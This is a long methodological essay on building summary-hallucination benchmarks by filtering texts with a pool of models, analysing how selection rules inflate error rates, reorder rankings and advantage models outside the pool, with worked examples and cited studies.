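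The equivalent for a summary benchmark would be to choose documents that are long, technical or full of easily confused details. This avoids having to choose a pool of models, and it keeps the set from being tied to particular models' weaknesses. But many of the chosen texts may turn out to be easy, and the builders would learn this only after paying for the labels. Models can also influence a benchmark without being used to filter it. GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions in *HalluHard* and is also one of the models tested on it.

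| Benchmark | Models used to filter | Condition for keeping an item | Does the benchmark score them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSumEval | Nine, weak to strong | At least one errs | Yes, all nine |
| SimpleQA Verified | Three proprietary | At least one errs | GPT-4o, yes |
| FACTS Parametric | Five open-weight | All err | Not among the proprietary models it ranks |
| FACTS Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash, without search | It errs | Yes, with search |
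| HalluHard | None | No condition on errors | Does not apply |

### Setting k

A higher k selects harder texts and also protects against false alarms by the judge. If the judge occasionally flags a faithful sentence, one such mistake is enough to admit a text when k = 1, but k = 2 requires two mistakes on the same text.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) offers some evidence on this. An automatic verifier checked answers from four arms of an experiment, and an audit then determined which of the flagged items were real hallucinations. Real hallucinations made up 26% of the items flagged in only one arm, 23% of those flagged in two, and 56% of those flagged in all four. As one would expect, the share was generally higher for items flagged in more arms, though it rose only at three and four. Each group had only 20 to 55 items, and the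 study tested answers to questions about guidelines, not summaries.

Even with four flags, a third of the items resulted from the verifier's mistakes. Raising k removes mistakes that a verifier makes at random, but not those it repeats every time. If the verifier misreads an ambiguous sentence in the source, it may flag every summary that reads the sentence correctly, and the text then passes even the strictest rule.

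Wrong reference answers in question answering have the same effect. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed on 160 of the more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. On seven of those questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong option out of nine. The models may have shared a misconception, but an error in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Keeping only items on which all models err is therefore likely to raise the share of bad items, and builders should plan for people to check them.

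For most summary benchmarks, k = 2 or 3 with a large pool, or k = 1 with a few strong models, seems more sensible than either extreme. The best way to decide is to run the pool on about 200 texts as a pilot, have the judge label the summaries, and count the texts on which no model erred, one model erred, two erred, and so on. These counts show how many texts each k would keep, and they already reflect how often models err on the same texts. If the true selection rate is 13%, the pilot's estimate will usually be within five percentage points of it.

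As k rises, the builder has to go through more candidates and so needs more summaries. Filling n places with a pool of m models and a selection rate s takes about m × n / s summaries. For 225 places and the nine models above, that is 3,300 summaries at k = 1 and 9,000 at k = 2 if errors are independent. At k = 3 it is 38,000 if errors are independent but only about 16,000 if ρ is 0.5, which is roughly the number UniSumEval generated.

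Under a strict rule such as "all err", the builder can save computation by running one model at a time and dropping a text as soon as any model summarises it faithfully. If each model errs on 10% of texts, 90% drop out after the first summary.

### Choosing the pool

Strength matters most when choosing models for the pool. They should be about as good as the models that the benchmark will score, or only slightly worse. A model that errs on 40% of texts adds little information about which texts are hard for a model that errs on 2%, and if one model's error is enough to select a text (k = 1), the weaker model will account for most of the selected texts. Strong models cost more to run and err on fewer texts, so the builder needs more candidate documents, but these are usually the cheapest part of the work.

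Nine models from one developer may act more like two or three independent ones, and choosing models from different developers helps only somewhat. On a mixed set of benchmarks, Chen found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. (These are plain correlations of right-or-wrong scores, which run lower than ρ.) On MMLU-Pro, the gap was smaller, at 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates by 15 models, found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

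In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four answer options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models, even those with no evident connection. A Google model and one developed by Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Model names and developers are therefore a weak guide to how varied the models' errors will be. The pilot is a better guide because it shows which models keep failing on the same texts. If almost all of a model's errors fall on texts that another model in the pool has already caught,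 dropping it makes the selection cheaper at almost no loss.

The more accurate models are, the more alike their mistakes become, which makes it harder to choose models that are both strong and varied. This matters less for selecting texts than for voting, where models that share a mistake can outvote a correct answer. A benchmark builder most wants to find texts on which several strong models fail together, provided that the failures are real.

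The builder must also decide whether the pool should include the models to be scored. Including them saves money, because their summaries of the selected texts already exist, and ensures that the texts are hard for at least some of the models that people care about. But it also treats scored models unequally, because the texts are selected partly for the pool models' errors and not for those of a newcomer. The inequality grows as the rule requires more models to err. Under k = 1 with nine models, a pool model may have failed on only a few of the selected texts, but under "all err" it failed on all of them.

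Keeping the pool separate from the scored models, as in FACTS Parametric, is better when the builder intends to publish a ranking. Complete separation is probably impossible, because an older model from the same developer is related to the model being scored, and the judge usually comes from one of the same few companies. The builder can at least keep the scored models out of the pool and publish which pool models failed on each text. Anyone who doubts the ranking can then remove one pool model's contributions and see whether the order changes.

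## What selection does to hallucination rates and rankings

Discarding the texts that every model in the pool summarised correctly raises the hallucination rates of all those models. It may also change which model looks best, depending on the selection rule and the pool's members. A small invented example shows how.

Suppose a benchmark builder has 1,000 candidate texts and a pool of three summarisers, A, B and D. Each model writes one summary of every text, and a judge that makes no mistakes checks every summary. The table groups the texts by which models hallucinated.

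| Models that erred | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| A only | 50 |
| B only | 10 |
| D only | 10 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A and D | 5 |
| B and D | 20 |
| All three | 5 |
| None | 895 |

Model A made errors on 65 texts, and models B and D on 40 each, so their base rates are 6.5%, 4% and 4%. A is the least reliable of the three, but most of its errors are on texts that the other two handled correctly. B and D often fail on the same texts, as two models from one developer might.

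### When one error is enough

If a text needs only one error to qualify (k = 1), 105 texts remain. All 65 of A's errors are on these texts, because an error by A is enough to keep a text. A's hallucination rate on the selected set is 65/105, or 61.9%, and B and D each have a rate of 40/105, or 38.1%. The rates are far higher than before selection, but A still errs about 1.6 times as often as B.

The same holds for any pool. Suppose there are N candidate texts, a pool model has base rate p, and the rule has selection rate s. The model errs on pN texts. The rule keeps sN texts, including all of those pN, so

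rate on the selected texts = pN / sN = p / s

Selection divides every pool model's base rate by the same number, s, so it preserves the order of the models and the ratios between their rates. In the example s is 0.105, so every rate rises about 9.5-fold, and the gap between A and B grows from 2.5 percentage points to 23.8. A reader who knows s can recover a model's base rate by multiplying its rate after selection by s. For B, 38.1% times 0.105 is 4%.

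The formula also shows that a score means little without the selection rate. At least one of the m pool models erred on every selected text, so their average hallucination rate on those texts is at least 1/m. For example, if three models were tested on the same 1,000 texts and each erred on a different one, the benchmark would contain three texts and each model would have a hallucination rate of 33.3%.

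This kind of selection also produces no new evidence about which pool model is better. A erred where B did not on 55 texts, and B erred where A did not on 30. A paired comparison of the two models rests mainly on those two counts, which are the same in the 105 selected texts as in the full 1,000. Selection does reduce human labelling. In the earlier sample-size calculation, a fivefold rise in hallucination rates cut the number of summaries needed per model from about 3,800 to about 680. Under this rule a fivefold rise means a selection rate of 20%, so the builder has to run about 3,400 candidates through the automatic judge to find 680 texts, which is nearly as many as a random benchmark would need.

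Readers can work back to base rates only if the builder publishes the selection rate. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception for models that read images, removes questions that its screening models find too easy. The paper describes the effect on rankings as "unknown". It does not name the screening models or give the threshold or the number of questions removed, so readers cannot tell how much of the difficulty came from the filter.

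### When two models must err

If the builder requires at least two models to err (k = 2), only 35 texts remain. A erred on 15 of them, and B and D erred on 30 each.

| Model | Base rate | At least one errs (105 texts) | At least two err (35 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| B | 4.0% | 38.1% | 85.7% |
| D | 4.0% | 38.1% | 85.7% |

Model A, the worst of the three, now appears to be the best, with half the hallucination rate of the other two, even though the summaries haven't changed. The stricter rule discards every text on which only one model erred, which removes 50 of A's 65 errors but only 10 of B's 40.

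If u is the share of all candidate texts on which a model errs alone, its rate on the selected texts is

(p − u) / s

A's score is (6.5 − 5.0) / 3.5, or 42.9%. Multiplying that score by the selection rate gives 1.5%, the share of texts on which A and at least one other model erred. A reader has to add the 5% on which A erred alone to recover the full 6.5%. A builder who uses k = 2 should therefore publish the share of texts on which each pool model erred alone.

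The reversal depends on B and D failing together. In the example, they both fail on 25 texts, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than two. If all three models had the same base rates but independent errors, the hallucination rate on the selected texts would be about 77% for A and 62% for B. A's rate would still be higher, but only 1.24 times B's, compared with 1.63 times before selection. In general, when errors are independent, selection with k = 2 preserves the order of the models but shrinks the ratios between their rates.

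The example is extreme, but Chen and Kim and colleagues found that different models' errors in question answering overlap a good deal, and more so among models from the same developer. At k = 2, adding a near-copy of one model to a large pool would admit almost all of that model's errors but few extra errors by the others, making that model look worse. Under "all err", only five texts remain in the example and every pool model has a 100% hallucination rate, so the models can't be ranked.

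This is a serious drawback of requiring two or three errors, which is otherwise a good rule. Builders who mainly want to guard against the judge's false alarms can have people check the flags instead. Those who want harder texts can still use the stricter rule to choose them, but should not rank the pool models by their scores on those texts.

### A model from outside the pool

Suppose somebody later tests a new model, C, which had no part in the selection. On the original 1,000 texts, C would make 40 errors, as many as B. Of these, 22 are on the 105 texts that the "at least one" rule kept, and the other 18 are on discarded texts. C's error rate on the benchmark is therefore 22/105, or 21.0%, compared with 38.1% for B.

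The two models are equally reliable on the candidate texts, yet C appears to hallucinate little more than half as often. Every error B made brought its own text into the benchmark, so all 40 count against it. An error by C counts only if A, B or D happened to err on the same text. If c is the share of a model's errors that fall on selected texts, then

rate on the selected texts = c × p / s

For a pool model under the "at least one" rule, c is 1. For C it is 22/40, or 0.55.

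The same arithmetic appears in research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, where evaluators sometimes look only at correct answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives a general formula for the resulting bias, which is the covariance between the measured trait and selection, divided by the probability of selection. For a summary benchmark, the trait is an error by the model under test. Candidates that were selected and on which C erred make up 2.2% of all candidates. If C's errors were independent of selection, that share would be 4% × 10.5%, or 0.42%. The difference, 1.78%, is the covariance. Dividing it by 0.105 gives 17 percentage points, the rise from C's base rate of 4% to its score of 21%. The same calculation for B gives a rise of 34 points, because every candidate on which B errs is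 selected.

The outside model's advantage could be much larger than this. If C's errors were unrelated to the pool's, about 10.5% of them would fall on selected texts, and C would score 4% on the benchmark, the same as its base rate. B's rate would then be 9.5 times C's. Unrelated errors give an outside model an advantage of 1/s over a pool model with the same base rate. This advantage grows as the filter tightens, so making the benchmark harder this way also risks making it less fair. At UniSumEval's selection rate of 67%, the advantage would be only a factor of 1.5.

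Builders usually select their texts once and then test new models on them for years, so almost every later model is in C's position. A company that released C could truthfully announce that C hallucinates on 21% of the texts where B hallucinates on 38%, and most readers would take that as progress. A new model could even be considerably worse than B, and less reliable than A, and still appear to beat B. If 55% of its errors fell on selected texts, it would score worse than B only if its base rate were above 7%. A chart of scores over time would show a sudden improvement between the pool models and the later ones.

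Whether the bias helps or hurts the models used to build a benchmark depends on how the builder uses them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, warns that such models may gain an advantage because their behaviour has shaped the data. But when the builder keeps texts because the models made errors on them, those models are at a disadvantage.

#### What testing an outside model can establish

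Some builders test a model outside the pool used for selection, to check that the selected items are not hard only for the models in it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this for SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The people writing its questions saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question if all four were right. Wei and colleagues then tested Anthropic's Claude models and concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models in general. The best Claude model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

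That conclusion is reasonable, but model C's results would support the same conclusion. C errs on 21% of the selected texts and only 2% of the rejected ones, so the selected texts are harder for it, yet its score is still unfairly low next to B's. A poor score from an outside model shows that the difficulty carries over to other models. To judge whether the comparison is fair, a builder would also need both models' error rates on the rejected texts.

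SimpleQA also shows why the definition of an error matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 36.1% of the questions wrong and GPT-4o 60.8%, even though GPT-4o got more right. Much of the difference arises because Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. Some of it might come from the way questions were selected, which required a wrong answer from an OpenAI model. The two effects cannot be separated using the published scores.

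#### Ways to put old and new models on equal terms

The cleanest remedy is to add C to the pool and repeat the selection on the original 1,000 texts. C's 18 other errors then bring in 18 more texts, for a total of 123. A now scores 52.8%, and B, C and D all score 32.5%, so models with equal base rates have equal scores again. This requires the builder to have kept the rejected texts, the judge to check C's summaries of all 1,000 texts, and people to label all four models' summaries of the new texts. It also changes every published score, which may be why it seems unattractive for a leaderboard.

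An easier method is to ignore each pool model's own vote and score it only on texts that another pool model got wrong. B then has 30 errors on 95 texts, or 31.6%. That is closer to C's 21.0%, and the remaining gap exists because B shares so many errors with D. But A now has 15 errors on 55 texts, or 27.3%, so it looks better than B again. Removing a model's own vote discards the errors that it makes alone, just as requiring two errors does. The calculation helps show how much a model's own vote affects its score, but it is a poor basis for a ranking.

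A reader without access to the rejected texts can at least avoid comparing pool models with outside models. If both models are from outside the pool, neither one's failures were used to select the texts, but their errors can still overlap with the pool's to different degrees, particularly if one is closely related to a pool model.

### New summaries of the same texts

All the rates so far come from the same summaries that were used to select the texts. A benchmark builder could instead have the models summarize the selected texts again and use only the new summaries. At a temperature above 0, the new summaries will differ, and some of the errors will disappear.

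Suppose a model summarises 1,000 texts, hallucinating half the time on 100 tricky texts and 2% of the time on the other 900. In the first run, it will hallucinate on about 50 of the tricky texts and 18 of the easy ones, for a base rate of 6.8%. The benchmark builder keeps only those 68 texts. The model's hallucination rate on its first-run summaries of them is 100%, because the texts were selected for those hallucinations.

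On new summaries of the same 68 texts, the model errs on about 25 of the 50 tricky texts and probably on none of the 18 easy ones, so its rate is now about 37%. The model has not improved. Its errors on these texts in the first run were partly due to chance, and many did not recur in the second. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any set of items chosen for extreme results.

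If q is the model's probability of erring on a given text, the expected error rate on new summaries of the selected texts is the average of q² over all candidate texts, divided by the average of q. This rate is 100% only if the model gets each text either always wrong or never wrong, and it falls further as errors depend more on chance.

With new summaries, the base rate also can't be recovered by multiplying the error rate on the selected texts by the selection rate. Multiplying 37.3% by 6.8% gives 2.5%, far below the true 6.8%. The calculation leaves out errors on the 932 rejected texts, and the model would err on about 43 of those (4.6%) on a second attempt.

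New summaries do make comparisons with outside models fairer. An exact copy of this model that took no part in the selection would have a hallucination rate of about 37%, while the original would have a rate of 100%. If both wrote new summaries, both rates would be about 37%. New summaries remove the part of the outside model's advantage that comes from luck, but an outside model that finds different texts difficult would still have an advantage.

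This is a reason for builders to keep both sets of results if possible. The original summaries and the selection rate can be used to estimate the pool models' base rates on the candidates. New summaries are better for a ranking that includes later models.

#### How much of the difficulty goes away

No summary benchmark among the main cases reports both rates, but three studies of other tasks give an idea of how much luck can matter.

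For *Beat the AI* (2020), people wrote reading-comprehension questions that a chosen model got wrong, so that model scored zero on them. The researchers then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. The retrained models' answers exactly matched the reference answers on 10.7% to 19.7% of the development questions, depending on the model. Retraining is a bigger change than asking the same model again.

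*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) kept expert-written questions that leading models could not answer or, for multiple-choice questions, answered worse than chance on average. From more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went on to human review. On the final set of 2,500, models of the time still answered a few correctly, with GPT-4o scoring 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%. Phan and colleagues attributed these correct answers to "inherent noise in model inference" and warned against reading much into small changes near zero. The models had evidently failed most of the questions for lasting reasons rather than by chance.

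Luck seems to matter more in SkillsBench, a benchmark that measures whether instruction files help AI coding agents. Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed its public runs in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* and found that scores were lower with the files in 169 of 1,421 combinations of task and agent. If the files had no effect, random variation between runs would have produced about 328 such losses, so the count doesn't show that the files did harm. Each combination had at most three runs with the files and three without, so a single failed run could lower a score by 33 points. Thirteen tasks with an overall loss appeared in both batches of runs, and eight of them showed a loss in one batch and a gain in the other.

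Summaries generated at a temperature of 1 probably vary by chance more than answers to the exam questions do, and less than the agent runs. UniSumEval has only one summary per model and text, which is not enough to confirm this.

A builder can reduce the role of luck by requiring the same model to err on two separate summaries of a text. In the example above, this keeps about 25 texts, nearly all tricky, and the model's hallucination rate on new summaries of them is about 49%. Requiring only one error selected 68 texts, 18 of which were easy ones that the model had got wrong by chance. Requiring two errors from one model takes twice as many summaries and more candidate texts, but it keeps texts that expose weaknesses peculiar to that model, which requiring errors from two different models would discard.

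If a model helped select the texts, its score exaggerates how hard they are for other models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that their choice of filtering model also changed the rankings. They recommend against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the models that filtered it.

### UniSumEval's scores before selection

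UniSumEval nearly meets the conditions for recovering base rates. It kept texts on which at least one model in the selection pool erred, the pool included all nine models it scores, and Lee and colleagues used the same summaries for selection and scoring. The selection rate was about 0.67.

The benchmark reports the share of faithful sentences, which can also be adjusted to cover all 1,800 candidates. The judge found no faulty sentences in any of the nine summaries of a rejected text, so rejected texts add nothing to any model's count of faulty sentences. GPT-4-turbo's faithfulness score of 96.8% means that 3.2% of its sentences were faulty on the selected texts. Multiplying by 0.67 gives about 2.1% for all candidates. The same calculation lowers Claude 2.1's rate from 2.6% to 1.7% and BART's from 15.9% to 10.6%.

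These estimates are rough, partly because the judge selected the texts but people supplied the final labels. When people overturn a false flag on a selected text, the estimate is unharmed because it uses the corrected score. Errors that the judge missed are a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes that the rejected texts contain none. On the selected texts, workers marked errors in 2.84% of the proprietary models' sentences that the judge had passed. If the same were true of the rejected third of the texts, GPT-4-turbo's figure would rise by about 0.9 points to 3.1%, and almost all of the effect of selection would disappear. The estimate of 2.1% is probably too low, but 3.1% is probably too high, because the 2.84% counts each worker's label separately and the rejected texts were presumably easier.

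The workers' labels may also have been lenient, as Min and colleagues concluded when they rechecked a sample. If so, the figures before and after the correction are both too low.

Equal sampling from the nine datasets adds more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues drew 25 texts from each dataset regardless of how many had qualified. The correct calculation therefore multiplies each dataset's error rate by its own selection rate and then averages the nine results, but only the overall selection rate is available. GPT-4-turbo's share of faulty sentences ranged from zero in the booking conversations to 7.9% in the meetings, so the result depends heavily on which datasets had high selection rates.

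The published figures put GPT-4-turbo's overall hallucination rate between about 1.2% and 2.8%. Each dataset had between 25 and 200 qualifying texts, for a total of 1,199. The rate would be about 2.8% if as many of these texts as possible came from the datasets where GPT-4-turbo did worst, and about 1.2% if as many as possible came from those where it did best. The higher end is more plausible because datasets where models make more errors should also have more qualifying texts, but GPT-4-turbo's weak spots may not match those of the whole pool of models.

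## Evidence on models inside and outside the pool

The size of outside models' advantage depends on how much models' errors overlap, which has to be measured on real models. If all models fail on much the same texts, the selected texts will be nearly as hard for an outside model as they were for the pool. Researchers have measured this overlap mostly in classification and question answering, so the evidence applies to summaries only by analogy.

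### Eighteen models take turns as the filter

The closest thing to a controlled experiment is still the one that Phang and colleagues ran in 2021. Benchmark builders had already been using models to discard easy items, first in SWAG in 2018 and then, with stronger models, in its successor HellaSwag in 2019. To test how much the choice of filtering model matters, Phang and colleagues used each of 18 models in turn as the filter and scored all 18 on the items that remained. The models had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One of them, BART-Large, later joined UniSumEval's pool.

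Two of the four datasets used, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This task is close to checking a summary, as a judge does, but not to writing one. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

On MNLI, the filtering algorithm, AFLite, removes examples that simple classifiers label correctly from the filter model's own representation of the text.

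1. Train the filter model on 10% of the training examples, then use it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
2. Draw 50,000 training examples at random and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from those numbers. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
3. Have all 64 classifiers label every evaluation example.
4. Remove each evaluation example that at least 75% of the classifiers (48 of the 64) labelled correctly.
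5. Remove up to 10,000 of the most predictable training examples by the same standard, and return to step 2 with what is left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 10,000, or when the training set has shrunk to a target size.

The first round removed more than half of the evaluation examples in most cases. An example stays only if at least 17 of the 64 classifiers get it wrong, so one chance error is not enough to keep it. UniSumEval, by contrast, keeps a text if a single sentence is flagged.

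Phang and colleagues also trained the models they scored separately from the partly trained copies they used as filters, and averaged results over several random restarts. A model's score therefore doesn't include the errors used to select the examples. As with new summaries of selected texts, any remaining penalty for the filter model comes mainly from lasting weaknesses.

#### Harder for everyone

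The difficulty carried over to other models. On the full MNLI evaluation set, 16 of the 18 models scored between 80% and 91%. After filtering with the strongest model, DeBERTa-v3-Large, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. Stronger filters generally lowered scores on all four datasets. Scores fell less on the two commonsense tests, where most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suggest that these tests were harder to begin with, so the simple classifiers had fewer easy examples to find.

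The weakest models, however, did slightly better on three of the datasets as the filter got stronger. This may be because weak models rely on crude rules of thumb. A weak filter would keep the examples that break those rules, while a strong filter would solve and discard them. If so, a weak pool partly selects examples that weak models in particular get wrong, which is another reason to choose a pool about as strong as the models to be scored.

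#### Unstable rankings

The ranking of the models changed with the filter. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on the commonsense tests, but the strongest filters scrambled the ranking on MNLI and SNLI.

Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for this. Filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or a strong filter may leave mostly examples on which every model is close to guessing, which makes the models hard to rank. After the strongest filters, all the scores on MNLI and SNLI fell between about 35% and 45%. Eighteen models spread over ten points are on average 0.6 points apart, so if 1,000 examples remained, six more correct answers would typically move a model up a place. Each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neighbouring models could easily swap places by chance.

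The second reading seems to explain much of the scrambling, which would be good for summary benchmarks because their scores are far from chance. The problem in UniSumEval was that strong models still got nearly every sentence right. A builder who used a very strict selection rule might still see scrambling, though.

Random shuffling explains the third result less well. When the filter and the scored model shared a base model, the scored model usually fell several places, and none rose. Shuffling would produce some of these falls, because a model that starts at the top can only fall. But it should also have lifted some models in the middle.

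Better evidence against luck comes from ANLI, a dataset whose human writers tried to fool a particular model, which was RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds. Phang and colleagues trained their own RoBERTa-Large on ordinary data and tested it on those rounds. Most of the other models scored at chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. Guessing would have produced a score near chance, so the model must have favored the wrong labels. The evidence is thin because only two of the 18 models had been targets for human writers.

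Phang and colleagues still consider adversarial construction workable. They advise testing a wide range of models on the resulting benchmark. They also suggest filtering with several different models, or weighting the examples each one selects, so that the penalty does not fall entirely on one model. UniSumEval roughly follows the suggestion to filter with several models, using a pool of nine. This would not fix another problem Phang and colleagues found, that the filters favoured examples whose labels people had disputed.

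### TruthfulQA's two halves

*TruthfulQA*, a benchmark from the same year, allows a check on a model that generates its own answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that invite common misconceptions. They tested the first batch on GPT-3-175B, OpenAI's largest model at the time, by randomly sampling several answers to each question. They dropped the questions it answered correctly every time, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

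Human graders gave each answer a truth score from 0 to 1, counting answers such as "I have no comment" as true. Lin and colleagues report average scores for all 817 questions and for the 380 unfiltered ones, which is enough to calculate the average for the filtered questions. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Model | Filtered half | Unfiltered half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-175B (the filter) | 14.4 | 28.4 | −14.0 |
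| GPT-3-6.7B | 21.7 | 25.8 | −4.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 23.8 | 28.7 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2-1.5B | 28.9 | 29.8 | −0.9 |
| UnifiedQA-2.8B | 39.6 | 37.5 | +2.1 |

GPT-3-175B scored the same as GPT-J and GPT-2 on the unfiltered questions, but seven points below the next-lowest model on the filtered ones. Its 14-point drop is almost five times the standard error, while the other four differences are small enough to be due to chance.

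So the filter made the questions much harder for the model it used and perhaps no harder for other models. The MNLI result looks like the opposite because MNLI contained thousands of easy examples for a filter to remove. Lin and colleagues designed every question in both halves to make models answer wrongly, so the filter could add little general difficulty, and what it did add was specific to GPT-3-175B. A builder who starts with documents already chosen for being hard should expect a similar result.

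The writers wrote the unfiltered questions later, after learning what kinds of questions GPT-3-175B gets wrong, so some of its weaknesses probably shaped those questions too. If so, the 14-point drop is an underestimate.

The filter also affected part of the benchmark's best-known finding, that larger models were less truthful. Over all 817 questions, GPT-3's scores fell with each increase in size, from 33.0 to 30.9 to 23.6 to 20.9. On the unfiltered half, the scores were 37.8, 31.6, 25.8 and 28.4, so they still fell up to 6.7 billion parameters, but the largest model did slightly better than the next one down. GPT-3's final drop on the full set therefore seems to come from the filter. The rest of the finding holds, and Lin and colleagues point out that the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models show a similar decline although nobody filtered questions against them.

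#### The same model with another prompt

Lin and colleagues also scored GPT-3-175B with several other prompts, and the results suggest that the penalty depends on more than the model. With a prompt to take each question literally and decline unless certain, the model scored 57.8 on the filtered half and 59.5 on the unfiltered half. The gap was 1.7 points, compared with 14.0 for the original prompt. The remaining prompts gave gaps of 4.9 to 7.5 points.

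The filter had therefore found questions that this model got wrong under one prompt. If summaries behave similarly, a pool model will lose part of its disadvantage when it is scored with a different prompt, such as one asking for a shorter summary, and will appear to have improved. Builders should choose one prompt before they select the texts and use it for scoring too, or at least have the pool models write new summaries whenever the prompt changes.

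### Exchanging the filter model

Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, ran a smaller version of Phang and colleagues' experiment with recent models. DRBencher generates questions that require looking up something from clues and then calculating with its properties, such as the air pressure at the top of an unnamed mountain. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b writes and filters the questions. It tries each one ten times from memory and ten times with a browser, a Python interpreter and other tools. DRBencher discards a question if at least half of the attempts in either round are correct.

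To find out how much the choice of filter model mattered, the researchers kept the question writing fixed and ran the filter again with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The filter kept 113 questions with gpt-oss-120b and 193 with Llama. The two sets shared 89 questions, or 78.8% of the gpt-oss-120b set. The researchers stress this overlap and conclude that the choice of model only sets how hard the benchmark is.

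The overlap is smaller in the other direction. Of the 193 questions that survived filtering with Llama, gpt-oss-120b could usually solve 104, so only 46% survived both models. Filtering with Llama alone would have produced a set in which more than half of the questions were easy for gpt-oss-120b. The weaker models in UniSumEval's pool had the same effect.

The 78.8% also has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If nearly every candidate was hard for Llama, nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's questions would have survived Llama even if the two models' failures were unrelated. The overlap exceeds chance only if more than about 245 candidates entered the experiment, since 193 is 78.8% of 245. That seems likely, but the paper doesn't give the number.

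Six other models then answered the 268 questions that human reviewers had approved. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 20% right, so the questions were clearly hard for models outside the filter. It is unclear how much of this difficulty came from filtering, because the six models apparently answered from memory, and many of their failures involved exact figures that they recalled only partly. GPT-5.2, from the same developer as the filter, scored 10.6%, below Llama's 17.9%. This would fit a penalty for models related to the filter, but without scores on the rejected questions, the low score could equally reflect a weakness of GPT-5.2.

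### How often models err on the same items

The studies of filtering give different answers about how far difficulty carries over, presumably because the models' errors overlapped to different degrees. The overlap can be turned into a prediction. Suppose a builder selects texts with one model, and a second model has the same base rate p. Let r be the correlation between their errors, counting each text as 1 if a model errs and 0 if it doesn't. The second model's expected hallucination rate on the selected texts is then

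p + r(1 − p)

The outside model's hallucination rate on the selected texts stays at the base rate p when r is 0 and rises to 100% when r is 1. If p is 10%, the correlation of 0.46 that Chen found between models from different families gives a rate of 51%. The selecting model's rate on its original summaries is 100%, so the outside model looks about twice as reliable even though both have the same base rate.

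TruthfulQA gives a lower correlation. Lin and colleagues took the largest model from each of four families and counted how many of them answered each question truthfully. All four failed on 26.2% of the questions and all four succeeded on 4.2%, compared with the 19.0% and 0.9% expected if their errors were independent. These counts imply an average correlation of about 0.17, which would put an outside model's rate at 25% for a base rate of 10%. Current models are probably more correlated, because the models tested were old and quite different from one another, and many of UnifiedQA's truthful answers were uninformative.

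Several measurements from 2026 suggest that models tend to make the same errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7%. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors, which is roughly the error rate of random guessing.

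*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* is more useful here because it compares a model with itself as well as with others. On its 529 estimation questions, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty models provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Most of what makes a question hard for one of these models evidently makes it hard for the others too, but a good part is specific to each model. These correlations are for the size of an error, not whether one occurred, so they can't be used in the formula above.

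A third figure probably exaggerates the overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, some of this correlation arises because the models are scored against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who independently give an event a 5% chance will both be badly wrong if it happens.

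#### Which overlap matters for selection

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, so that accurate models wouldn't seem alike merely because both were usually right. But a rule for selecting hard texts depends on whether both models fail at all. Two summarisers may invent different things about the same confusing contract, which is still hard for both. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns with other measures, including one that counts every question on which either model errs, so their conclusion that accurate models' errors are converging may also apply to text selection. If it does, a text that is hard for one strong model should be more likely to be hard for another than was the case in 2021.

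*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a builder needs. Each model answers every question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, five times, which gives any two models 25 pairs of answers per question. The measure includes the probability that both answers in a pair are wrong given that at least one is, and it also requires the wrong answers to match. For summaries, a builder could drop the matching requirement and have two models each summarise a text five times.

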